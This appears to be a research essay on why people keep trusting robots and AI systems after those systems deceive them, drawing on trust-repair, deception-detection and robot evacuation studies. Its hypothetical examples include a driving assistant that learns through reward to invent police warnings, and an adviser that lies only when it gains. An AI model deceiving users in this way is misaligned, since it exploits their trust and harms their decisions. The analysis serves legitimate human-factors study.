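# Why people go on trusting robots and AI systems that have deceived them

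## What counts as over-trust after a deception

Over-trust is trusting or depending on a machine more than the evidence about it warrants. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, trace the idea to the 1990s, when researchers usually studied autopilots and factory automation and worried that they might fail. Deception adds a different problem. Suppose a car's driving assistant reports a police check ahead and the driver slows down, but he later learns that there was no check and that the warning was meant only to slow him down. Researchers have staged a similar scene as an experiment. If the same assistant warns of ice on a bridge the next evening, the driver has a few seconds to decide whether to brake.

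Braking might be sensible, since a device that invents police checks may still have a working thermometer, and braking needlessly is much less dangerous than skidding. But if the driver brakes because it hasn't occurred to him that this warning could also be false, his reasoning has gone wrong, even though a passenger would see no difference. We need some terms to distinguish these two cases.

### Trust, reliance and what remains of them

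Trust is a person's belief or feeling that he or she can depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. John Lee and Katrina See define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Aroyo and colleagues list this definition among the most common in the robotics literature. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, and researchers measure it by watching whether people follow that advice. A driver who brakes because an assistant advises it is relying on the assistant, whether or not he trusts it.

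Exposure is when a person learns that the system's statement was false, or that it was meant to mislead. A driver who finds the road empty after a warning learns that the warning was false, but he needs more evidence to know that it was meant to mislead him. Residual trust is the trust or reliance that remains after a person learns of the deception. This trust is not necessarily excessive. Calibrated reliance means following advice when, and only when, it is likely to be better than one's own judgement, and a person who does this may still have a good deal of residual trust.

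Aroyo and colleagues give two older definitions of over-trust. Lee and See describe a poor match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Alan Wagner and colleagues describe a person who misunderstands the risk of an action because he underestimates how likely the robot is to fail, how serious a failure would be, or both. Wagner's definition is useful because it names two quantities that an experimenter could try to measure. But both definitions were developed for machines that break. The driver may judge the assistant's capabilities correctly (the radar works, the map is current) and still trust it too much because he has misjudged the purpose of its warnings. Largely for this reason, Aroyo and colleagues want to distinguish over-trust in a machine's integrity from over-trust in its reliability.

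Research on how trust breaks makes the same distinction. A competence violation is a loss of trust caused by apparent inability or error, and an integrity violation is one caused by apparent dishonesty or a broken promise. The type depends on how the failure appears to the person, so a driver who blames the invented police check on a bad map experiences a competence violation, even though the assistant deceived him. Trust repair is anything a system says or does afterwards to win trust back, such as an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

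The trust people report on questionnaires often differs from the trust they show in their behaviour. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), participants interacted with a home companion robot that either worked correctly or behaved faultily. The faults lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to have much effect on whether they complied with its unusual requests. Compliance did depend on the kind of request, for instance on whether its effects could be undone. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that people had become properly sceptical, but might conclude the opposite from their compliance alone.

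*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the link between the two across research on automation and found that the correlation was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their agreement with its recommendations, which would account for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But it also reports negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.35, for its separate experimental conditions, so the positive correlation deserves little weight.

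Reliance depends on the alternatives and the stakes as well as on trust, so how much people rely on a system can differ from how much they trust it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI, with complaints such as "It's terrible at math", but used it heavily because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Conversely, a driver who fully trusts his navigation system will ignore it on his own street.

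How often people follow advice does not show whether they follow it too much. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. They stress that a person who already favours answer B, sees the AI recommend B and keeps B has agreed with the advice without necessarily relying on it. Most of the experiments therefore record an answer before the advice and another after it. Researchers can then see whether people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, called relative AI reliance, and whether they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong, called relative self-reliance. Excessive reliance on a deceiver would show up as people giving up correct answers to follow its wrong advice.

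Even this leaves out change over time. Residual trust is what remains of an earlier level of trust, but Raees and Papangelis note that most studies score each interaction by fixed measures and seldom follow how reliance develops. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, argues that a high or low trust score cannot by itself show good judgement. Good judgement requires that trust change with the evidence about the system and that the person's actions fit the risk of the task.

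### Errors, designed lies and learned lies

The assistant may have given the false police warning because its map was out of date. Or the manufacturer may have written a rule telling it to report a police check whenever the car exceeds the limit. It's also possible that nobody wrote such a rule, and the company trained the assistant by rewarding outputs that preceded a drop in speed. In that case, reports of police, true or not, would have earned more reward than polite reminders, so training would have made them more frequent.

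The driver sees the same empty road in all three cases, but the cause of the false warning affects where and when the next one will appear. An old map produces false warnings wherever it is out of date, regardless of his speed. The manufacturer's rule produces them when he is speeding, and the trained habit does roughly the same. The manufacturer knows about its rule and can delete it, whereas a company whose training produced the habit may be unaware of it and sincerely deny that it exists.

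Danaher's *Robot Betrayal*, a guide to the ethics of robot deception, draws the line in about the right place. On his account, a robot deceives when it gives a signal, in speech, appearance or behaviour, that violates the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, and when this serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party. The old map does not deceive by this definition, because it serves no ulterior end. Danaher allows that a sophisticated robot might learn deceptive goals of its own while pursuing a more general goal. In other cases he expects the ulterior end to be that of designers and manufacturers, and he recommends asking whose motives any robot's signals really serve.

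Danaher then sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. The invented police check is one example, and Danaher's is a diagnostic robot that misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state it lacks, as when the assistant's voice trembles with concern for the driver. In hidden state deception, the robot uses a signal to conceal a capacity or state it has. Danaher's example is a robot that turns its eyes away from its user while a concealed camera keeps recording.

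He thinks the trembling voice is usually not deception, because outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of inner states, in people as in machines. He describes hidden state deception as betrayal. The robot ethicist Henrik Sætra objects to this division. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of deception in human-robot interaction by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reports his argument that people infer hidden states from superficial ones, so the two kinds of deception belong together and both can be forms of betrayal.

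Whichever view of the ethics is right, people discover each type of deception differently, and this affects how their trust can change afterwards. They can check an external lie against the facts. With a trembling voice, there may be nothing to discover, because the driver knew all along that the voice was synthetic and responded to it anyway, which Sætra calls partial deception. People learn about a concealed camera only when somebody finds or discloses it. One discovery can also lead to another. A driver who learns the reason for the false police check also learns of a purpose that he had no reason to suspect from the assistant's ordinary behaviour.

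People do tell the types apart. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 participants each read a short story about one of Danaher's three types. They rated hidden state deception the most deceptive and approved of it least. They found the external and superficial types about equally deceptive, but generally approved only of the external one. Readers of the hidden state story often implicated someone other than the robot. Each type had only one story, so the plots may explain part of the difference in ratings. The participants also only read about deception and were not deceived by a robot themselves.

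Several researchers hold that only people can deceive. Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot cannot technically deceive, though it can be an instrument of deception, and that the humans who develop it bear the whole responsibility. Aroyo and colleagues argue that the social robots of their day have no intentions, so any deception is a by-product of human design, deliberate or not. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, conclude instead that deception does not require intention, because the person deceived can form a false belief that nobody intended.

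Much of this dispute is about blame, but the driver only needs to predict the next warning. To do that, he needs to know whether the false warnings serve a goal, not whether the system has a mind. For his purposes, then, deception means causing a false belief by design or in pursuit of a goal, rather than through malfunction or ignorance. This definition includes the trained habit, which fits awkwardly into the instrument view because nobody wanted the lie. It excludes the old map, however badly the map misled him. Most of the direct evidence concerns lies that somebody designed. Esposito and colleagues, for instance, included only purposefully programmed behaviour in their review, so its 16 studies cannot show how people respond to deception that a system learned in training.

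### How much trust a falsehood should cost

Whether residual trust is excessive depends on what the evidence now supports, which can change quickly. For example, a user might consult an adviser that is either honest and right 90% of the time, or misleading and always wrong. If the user starts out 95% confident that the adviser is honest, its expected accuracy before it gives any answers is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

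Then one answer turns out to be false. An honest adviser gives a false answer one time in ten and a misleading adviser gives one every time, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{one falsehood}) = \frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.34$$

The next answer can be right only if the adviser is honest, which now has a probability of about 0.66. An honest adviser is right nine times in ten, so the next answer has a 59% chance of being right. The user began with odds of 1 to 19 that the adviser was misleading. Each falsehood multiplies those odds by ten, so they become 10 to 19 after the first and 100 to 19 after the second.

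| Falsehoods so far | Chance that the adviser is misleading | Expected accuracy of its next answer | Estimate by a user who never considers deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 86% | 90% |
| 1 | 34% | 59% | 90% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 90% |

The last column shows a user who is certain that the adviser is honest and 90% accurate, and who treats each falsehood as one of the expected 10% of errors. A less rigid user might also never consider deception but still learn from the track record, meaning the share of past advice that seemed correct to her. Suppose she starts out about as confident as if she had seen ten answers, nine of them right. After two more false answers, her estimate falls to nine out of twelve, or 75%, which is still 61 percentage points above that of the user who had allowed for the possibility that the adviser was a liar.

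Some trust should survive a single falsehood. On a question with two possible answers, advice that is right 59% of the time beats a coin toss, so a person with nothing better to go on should follow it, but someone whose own judgement is right 70% of the time should not. Following the advice is calibrated reliance for the first person and over-trust for the second, so an experimenter who knows only that participants kept following advice after one lie cannot yet call it a mistake.

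People could also reasonably differ quite a lot in how much they trust an adviser after one exposed falsehood, because they began with different levels of suspicion. A user who first put the chance of a misleading adviser at 1% would raise it to 9% after one falsehood and 50% after two, and would expect the advice to be right about 82% and then 45% of the time. After two falsehoods, both users would expect the advice to be right less than half the time.

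The arithmetic can overstate the case for suspicion because it treats an honest adviser's errors as independent. Real errors often share a cause. An old map that is wrong about one street, for example, is likely to be wrong about the next. If an honest adviser that has erred once has a 50% chance of erring again on a similar question, the second falsehood only doubles the odds that the adviser is misleading, and the probability is about 51% instead of 84%. Two false statements on unrelated matters are therefore stronger evidence of deception than two on the same matter.

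If an adviser is always wrong on questions with two options, a user who knows this can do the opposite and always be right. Doing the opposite of what the 14% adviser recommends would succeed about 86% of the time, while an adviser that is right 50% of the time is useless. Reversing the advice fails when there are many options, because it rules out only one of them, and it fails against a deceiver that adapts to it. It also makes reliance harder to measure, because a count of how often people follow advice would class a user who reverses it as not relying on the adviser at all, although every decision he makes depends on it.

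Real deceivers are seldom wrong every time, but in this model one true answer would prove the adviser honest. A more realistic adviser answers 95 routine questions correctly and gives false answers to the 5 from which it or its owner stands to gain. It is 95% accurate overall, compared with 90% for the honest adviser. But if each correct routine answer saves users a minute and each false answer loses them an hour, a user who follows every answer saves 95 minutes and loses 300. Outcome feedback, which means learning the correct answer after a decision, may not help if it arrives only for the routine questions, because the adviser's visible record is then perfect. A user who can tell which questions carry the conflict of interest can rely on the adviser for the other 95 and disregard it on those 5. This would not be over-trust, even though she would be following a known deceiver nearly all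 the time.

The driver is partly in her position, because he knows the assistant gave the police warning to slow him down. A warning of ice would also slow him down, so the lie gives him strong reason to doubt it, but much less reason to doubt a low-fuel light or an instruction to turn left. He may still brake for the ice warning, since losing ten seconds matters little compared with a skid and he can quickly check the outside thermometer. A better test of his trust would be a warning that slowed him down much more, such as one that sent him off the motorway onto an hour of slow roads. If he obeyed that as readily as he would have before he learned that the police warning was false, he would be trusting the assistant too much.

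## Explanations of why trust survives a lie

Suppose the driver obeys the diversion as readily as before. An observer could not tell why. The driver may have blamed the false warning on a glitch or forgotten it. He may also distrust the assistant thoroughly but obey because he has no other map. Reminding him that the assistant lied would help in only some of these cases.

At least seven mechanisms could keep people following a machine that has deceived them. Psychologists developed most of them for human advisers, or for machines that make mistakes but don't deceive, so applying them to a lying machine involves some guesswork. Any explanation must also account for the finding that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performs better than they do.

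### Mistaking a lie for a fault, or not suspecting one

People may take a machine's lie for a malfunction because they do not think machines have motives. Someone who learns that a human adviser told him something false will consider both ignorance and self-interest as causes, but if a machine told him the same thing, he may consider only bad data or a broken sensor. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) lists ability, integrity and benevolence (the absence of selfish or profit-seeking motives) as parts of trustworthiness. A malfunction counts only against ability, so a driver who blames a navigation system's false directions on an old map can still think the system honest and trust it about everything that doesn't depend on the map.

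Mistaking the lie for a malfunction would explain why a user still trusts the machine's honesty, but trust also depends on ability, and a machine that seems broken could lose more trust than one that seems deceptive. The explanation therefore works only if people also think the fault is rare, confined to one topic or already repaired. Alternatively, they may recognise the deception but blame the manufacturer and still trust the device.

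An experimenter could test this explanation by giving everyone the same false statement and then telling half of them that it served a purpose. The explanation predicts that this half will follow the next piece of advice less often. It would count against the explanation if people who described the statement in their own words as a lie followed the machine's advice as often as people who described it as a mistake.

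Truth-default theory deals with an earlier stage, before the person looks for a cause. The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed it to explain why people are so poor at spotting lies. He argues that people believe what others tell them, without even thinking of doubting it, until something triggers suspicion. Possible triggers include an obvious motive for lying, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, and a warning from someone else. If the triggers are strong enough, people become suspicious and start to weigh the evidence. If they then find too little evidence of a lie, they may stay suspicious or go back to believing.

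Levine considers this default useful, because most people are honest most of the time. His theory includes a simple model of why:

$$\text{accuracy} = h \times a_{\text{truths}} + (1-h) \times a_{\text{lies}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of messages that are honest, and the two values of $a$ are how often the person judges truths and lies correctly. A trusting person might judge 80% of truths and 30% of lies correctly. She would be right 55% of the time in a laboratory where half the messages are lies, and about 78% of the time where 95% of messages are honest, even though she is no better at detecting lies.

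Decent evidence suggests that people's default of believing other people is hard to dislodge. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) recalls that when he and Steve McCornack warned people about possible deception, this reduced their bias towards belief but did not remove it. He also points out that participants in psychology experiments almost never suspect that a fellow participant is one of the researchers' assistants.

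Levine's theory fits residual trust less well than it first appears to. Exposing a lie is about as strong a trigger for suspicion as there could be, so people should be suspicious immediately afterwards. Trust can return only if that suspicion fades. Levine says that suspicion takes effort, but none of the theory's propositions specifies how quickly it fades after a confirmed lie. The theory also concerns people talking to people. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people judging online information rejected true items more often than they accepted false ones. That may not be a fair test of the theory, since on Levine's account asking people whether something is true is itself a trigger for suspicion. For the same reason, a trust questionnaire may make people more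 suspicious than they would be at home.

If the truth default explains residual trust, fewer people should follow the system's advice just after its lie is exposed, and more should follow it as time passes. Reminding people to consider deception before each new piece of advice should keep that number low. If people said they suspected another lie but followed the advice anyway, that would count against the theory.

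A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, treats belief as an inference from whatever information a person has. Levine and Street describe it in *Lie–truth judgments* as a form of Bayesian reasoning and note that the two theories agree on many predictions about behaviour. Someone who believes a machine after one lie might not have considered deception, or might have considered it and concluded that most of what the machine tells him is still true. Counting how often he follows the machine's advice will rarely show which explanation is correct.

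### What the machine seems to know, and how well it argues

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s for people's tendency to let an automated aid's output replace their own search for information. This leads to errors of commission, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the aid reports a fire, and errors of omission, as when a pilot misses a real fire because the aid reported nothing. In both cases the pilot has other instruments that would show the mistake but has stopped reading them.

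Reliance could survive a lie because it is partly a habit of attention. A driver may sincerely say that he no longer trusts his navigation assistant and still not look at the road signs, because over several years he has got out of the habit.

People may also consider all the available evidence and still defer to a machine because they believe it has information they lack. They are often right, even when the machine lies, since a car's radar does detect obstacles in fog that the driver cannot see. Learning about an adviser's self-interest can even make the adviser seem better informed. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers took a blogger's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise and so found the blogger more persuasive, though less so when they deliberated about the disclosure. The idea that a machine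 could gain in the same way from being exposed as a liar is a guess.

An experimenter can test whether people follow a machine out of habit or out of deference. If they follow it out of habit, they will leave useful evidence unread, especially when they are busy. If they defer because they think the machine knows more, they will follow it less once they have all its data. Neither explanation fits people who read everything, know that the machine has no other data, and still follow it as often as before.

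Unlike a cockpit alarm, a chatbot can argue for its answer. A user has to remember the chatbot's track record and apply it to the question at hand, while the argument is already on the screen and addresses that question directly. If the user objects, the chatbot will produce another argument. A language model can write fluent reasons for a false answer as well as for a true one, so a user who judges each argument as it comes may effectively ignore the chatbot's record in every new conversation.

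Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* why earlier research had not settled the question. Research on human advisers had shown that people rely more on those whose past advice was accurate. But in most of those experiments the advice was a number or a choice between two options, which left the adviser little room to persuade. Open conversation could help people judge an adviser, because it shows more of what the adviser understands. It could also make them worse judges, because it leaves room for rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority.

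It is sometimes reasonable to be persuaded by an argument from a known liar. If the argument is a proof that the user can check line by line, its source hardly matters. But she makes a mistake if she can't check the argument and trusts it because it is fluent. Jones and colleagues also considered that a bad record might make people think harder about what the adviser tells them, which should give true claims an advantage over false ones.

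Researchers tested whether arguments outweigh a system's track record by comparing a conversation with the system to a bare statement of its answer. If arguments do outweigh the record, the conversation should persuade people even when the record is terrible, and the bare statement should persuade them much less. If people with the same knowledge of the record follow both equally, the arguments have no added effect.

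### A falsehood that outlives its correction

The continued influence effect is the tendency of a falsehood to go on affecting people's reasoning after they have accepted that it was false. The best-known demonstration is a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, in which people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a storage closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one corrected this, stating that the closet was empty. Readers could remember the correction, but many still mentioned the paint when they had to explain features of the fire, such as the thick smoke.

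One explanation is that people build a causal story from what they read. A correction removes the cause without replacing it, so people return to the old cause when they need to explain what happened. Another is that people recall the original claim more easily than the correction. The illusory truth effect is related but does not require a correction. Hearing a claim repeatedly makes it easier to process, which makes it seem more valid.

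In Danaher's example, a diagnostic robot misleads patients to sell them treatment. Suppose it tells a man he has a cracked tooth, and the clinic later admits this was untrue. He may still think of a crack the next time the tooth twinges. This is a lasting effect of the lie, but it isn't trust in the robot, and it might be just as strong if he had vowed never to use the robot again.

The continued influence effect explains why people keep believing the content of a lie, but it is a weaker explanation of why they believe the adviser's next statement. It could contribute indirectly, because someone who still half believes in the crack the robot falsely reported will also overestimate the robot's record. An experiment could separate lingering belief in the claim from trust in the adviser by introducing a new adviser, or none, after the correction. The old claim should still affect people's answers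 about the same subject but have little effect on unrelated questions. If people follow the exposed machine on entirely new matters, something other than this effect must be responsible.

### Following advice without trusting it

People may follow advice they no longer believe, although all the explanations so far assume that they follow it because some belief remains. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports a clear case of people trusting advice less and following it more.

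The experimenters paired 120 advisers with 120 choosers at a mobile laboratory in Pittsburgh. Each chooser picked one of two lotteries that awarded prizes on the roll of a die. Lottery A had the better prizes, and 98% of people in a pre-test preferred it. In two of the three conditions, an adviser won a roll of the die only if the chooser picked lottery B. In these conditions, 42% of choosers picked B when advisers kept their interest secret, and 76% picked it when the experimenters made advisers disclose their interest in writing.

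Disclosure had not made B look better to the choosers. Among those whose adviser recommended B, agreement that the adviser had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale with disclosure, and discomfort at turning the advice down rose from 2.57 to 3.14. Sah and colleagues call this a panhandler effect. Once both parties know what the adviser stands to gain, the advice becomes a request for a favour, which is unpleasant to refuse in person. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where the top prize was $50, more than double the earlier one. In that experiment, 30% chose B without disclosure and 75% chose it with disclosure.

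In a third experiment, 75% of choosers picked B when the adviser disclosed the conflict, but only 53% did when they read about it in a private note. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that the awkwardness of refusing explains the gap. Across the six experiments, pressure also fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) later added another source of pressure, which is people's worry that rejecting the advice will signal that they distrust the adviser.

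These results are strong for what they cover, because the choosers had full information about the prizes and so had little reason to defer to the adviser's knowledge. They are harder to apply to machines. The human advisers had disclosed an interest, whereas a deceptive machine has typically hidden one. A machine also has no prize to lose and no feelings to hurt, though some people may treat it as if it did, particularly if it has a face and a voice. People may also want to avoid disappointing a human nearby, such as the nurse who brought the robot in or the experimenter who is watching. If either kind of social pressure explains why people follow a machine's advice, they should follow it less often when no human or machine learns what they chose.

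People may also follow advice they doubt because checking it costs more than it is worth. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $L$ the loss from following wrong advice, and $c$ the cost of a check that would settle the matter. If ignoring the advice is no better an option, checking pays only when

$$p \times L > c$$

In the earlier Bayesian example, one falsehood raised the adviser's chance of giving a wrong answer from 14% to 41%. If a wrong route delays the driver by 20 minutes and checking the route takes 10, his expected delay from not checking rises from 2.8 minutes to 8.2. That is still less than 10, so he doesn't check before or after the lie. His trust has dropped a lot, but his behaviour hasn't changed. If a wrong route would delay him by an hour, the expected delay rises from 8.4 minutes to 24.6, so he has good reason to check after the lie but not before it.

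Having no alternative has much the same effect, as with the students who consulted an AI they thought poorly of because nobody else was awake. Effort may also matter because suspicion is tiring, according to Levine, and because some people enjoy thinking things through more than others do, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This explanation predicts that an easy check, a good alternative or higher stakes will make people less likely to follow a system without checking. People who ignore an easy, reliable check when a lot depends on it must have some other reason. If this explanation is right, much of the remaining reliance is not over-trust, because it is sensible not to spend ten minutes checking something to save eight.

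### Why people also abandon algorithms

People readily give up on algorithms that err, which is surprising given all these reasons to keep following them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model, with the correct answer after each. Some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's next ten predictions or on their own.

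The model predicted more accurately than the participants, who would have earned more by choosing it. But those who had seen it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 or 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 or 3.2 among those who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. The pattern also held when people predicted airline traffic, where their error was nearly twice the model's, and when they chose between the model and another participant's forecasts.

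Across the studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Those who did still tended to choose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite finding, that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, and named it algorithm appreciation. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the two findings. It found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not seem to call for personal treatment. This helps explain which adviser people prefer, but it doesn't address how discovering a falsehood affects that preference.

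I think differences between the situations explain most of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose between the model and a human for all the paid predictions at once. Their confidence in the model fell only to roughly the level of their confidence in themselves, and most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. Someone with no alternative could lose just as much confidence in a system and still follow it.

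They also saw the right answer every time, which people often don't in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to discount a consistently wrong chatbot only when they received such feedback. The model also gave only a number, without reasons, and rejecting it would offend no one, so neither argument nor social pressure could keep people following it.

Trust also depends on what people believe about the error. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms that err partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their mistakes. In the five studies of *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), simply labelling an algorithm as "learning" made people use it more. So believing that a falsehood was a malfunction can raise or lower trust. A driver should stop using a map if they think it will always be wrong, but can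 carry on if they think last night's update fixed it.

Trust may also depend on when errors happen and how large they are. Dietvorst and colleagues' model was nearly always off by some amount, so people could easily see that it was imperfect. A deceiver, by contrast, may be right on every routine question and lie only when it matters. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports that experienced participants, when advising others, favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. This preference would benefit a deceiver that is usually right, even if its few lies made it the worse choice overall.

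If this reconciliation is right, the same people should abandon a deceptive machine when they can see the correct answers and have an alternative, and stay with it when they have neither. It would be wrong if people who could see the correct answers and had an alternative still stayed with a machine that they knew had lied to them and that performed worse than the alternative. The mechanisms can also operate together, so an experiment that records only how often people follow advice will rarely show which one is responsible. The table lists comparisons that could distinguish them.

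| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie mistaken for a malfunction | People follow less once they learn that the falsehood served a purpose | People who call it a lie follow as often as people who call it an error |
| Truth default | Following recovers with time, and reminders about deception reduce it | People say they suspect another lie and follow anyway |
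| Automation bias | People leave useful evidence unread, especially when busy | People read all the evidence and follow just as often |
| Belief that the machine knows more | People follow less when they have the same data as the machine | Having the same data makes no difference |
| Argument outweighs record | Reasons win people over despite a bad record, and a bare answer does so much less | A bare answer works as well as a conversation |
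| Continued influence | The corrected claim still affects answers on its own subject, even with a new adviser | The effect appears only on new and unrelated claims |
| Social pressure | People follow less when nobody learns what they chose | People follow as often in private |
| Cost of checking | Cheap checks, good alternatives or higher stakes reduce unchecked following | People ignore a free, reliable check when a lot is at stake |
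| Algorithm aversion (predicts that trust will not survive) | Visible falsehoods drive people to an alternative, even a worse one | People see the falsehoods, have a good alternative and stay with the machine |

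## Experiments with robots that make mistakes

When a guide robot takes a wrong turn, people learn that it navigates badly, but they have no reason to think its makers meant to mislead them. Experiments with such robots therefore show how much trust survives a failure when nobody suspects an intent to deceive, which makes them a useful comparison for experiments with machines that lie. If people follow a robot that keeps getting lost as readily as one that has deceived them, the deception may explain little of what they do.

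Researchers have introduced failure in different ways. Some participants watched a robot make a mistake a few minutes before they had to decide whether to follow it. Others only heard a warning that it could be wrong, and others had to work out whether a mistake was the robot's or their own.

### Following a lost robot out of a fire

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how engineers at Georgia Tech staged a fire that year to see whether people would follow a robot that had just lost its way. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The participants, mostly college students, did not know the real purpose of the experiment or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some of them, the robot first went into the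 wrong room and circled it twice.

Once the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had glowing red lights and white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The participant could follow the robot or leave through the doorway they had entered by, which was marked with exit signs.

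*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes before. The researchers had expected these 13 people to refuse to follow it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Paul Robinette recalls that the team had expected some people, but not all, to trust the robot as a guide.

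Even if one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, everyone in a group as small as 13 would still follow it about one time in eighteen. Everyone also followed the robot that had behaved well, so the experiment could not show whether the earlier mistake made people more reluctant. It does show that people can still follow a robot shortly after watching it fail.

The researchers recruited 42 people, 16 of whom took part in smaller exploratory studies of other failures. In some of these, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others, it made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most of the people who saw it point there did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Some followed the robot's directions, but staying inside doesn't mean that most did, since a frightened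 person might also stand still and wait. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

It is harder to say whether the 26 people in the main experiment trusted the robot too much. There was smoke in the hallway they had entered through, which gave them some reason to go the other way whatever the robot did. A robot that can't find a conference room might still be able to lead people to an exit. But they knew that the entrance led outside, and their only evidence of another exit was the robot's directions. The dark room is better evidence of over-trust, because the participants could see that the robot's directions made little sense and knew another way out.

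The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure in the rush of the emergency. Alan Wagner, one of the team, also thought that people assume robots know more than they do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either. The participants may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, and that following its robot was therefore safe.

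### Repeating the evacuation

Later attempts to reproduce this result have had mixed success. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual version of the experiment in which remote participants followed a robot to a meeting room. The robot either made mistakes on the way or made none. When an emergency then began, the robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left.

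The researchers tried two forms of guidance. In one, which they call shepherding, the robot travelled with the person to the exit. In the other, a robot stayed in place and directed the person to the next robot along the route. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robot's guidance.

| What participants saw | Robot led them to the exit | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
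| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

The robot's mistake reduced the number of people who followed it by a fifth when there was no crowd, and by about three-quarters when a crowd was running the other way. The error seems to have stopped people from following the robot mainly when somebody else was showing them another way out. The participants in the staged fire had exit signs and their memory of the way in, but no other people to copy.

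How a robot guided people mattered more than whether it had made a mistake. 60% of people followed a robot that had made a mistake but then led them to the exit, while only 27% followed robots that had made no mistake but only pointed. Someone who looked only at how many people followed a robot could therefore mistake the effect of good directions for trust in the robot's competence.

People were also less forgiving of the robot in the virtual experiment than in the smoke. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Fear and time pressure may explain the difference. Wagner argues that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed, whereas participants in most robot experiments are relaxed and can think about it. Someone at home in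 front of a computer is in much the same position as those participants.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered study that repeated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in a matching virtual building. In both versions, a fire alarm interrupted people as they read an article, and a robot tried to guide them to a distant, unfamiliar exit although familiar exits were nearby. Their choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were similar in the two settings. This supports using virtual reality to study how people choose exits, but it doesn't show whether they overlook a robot's earlier mistakes.

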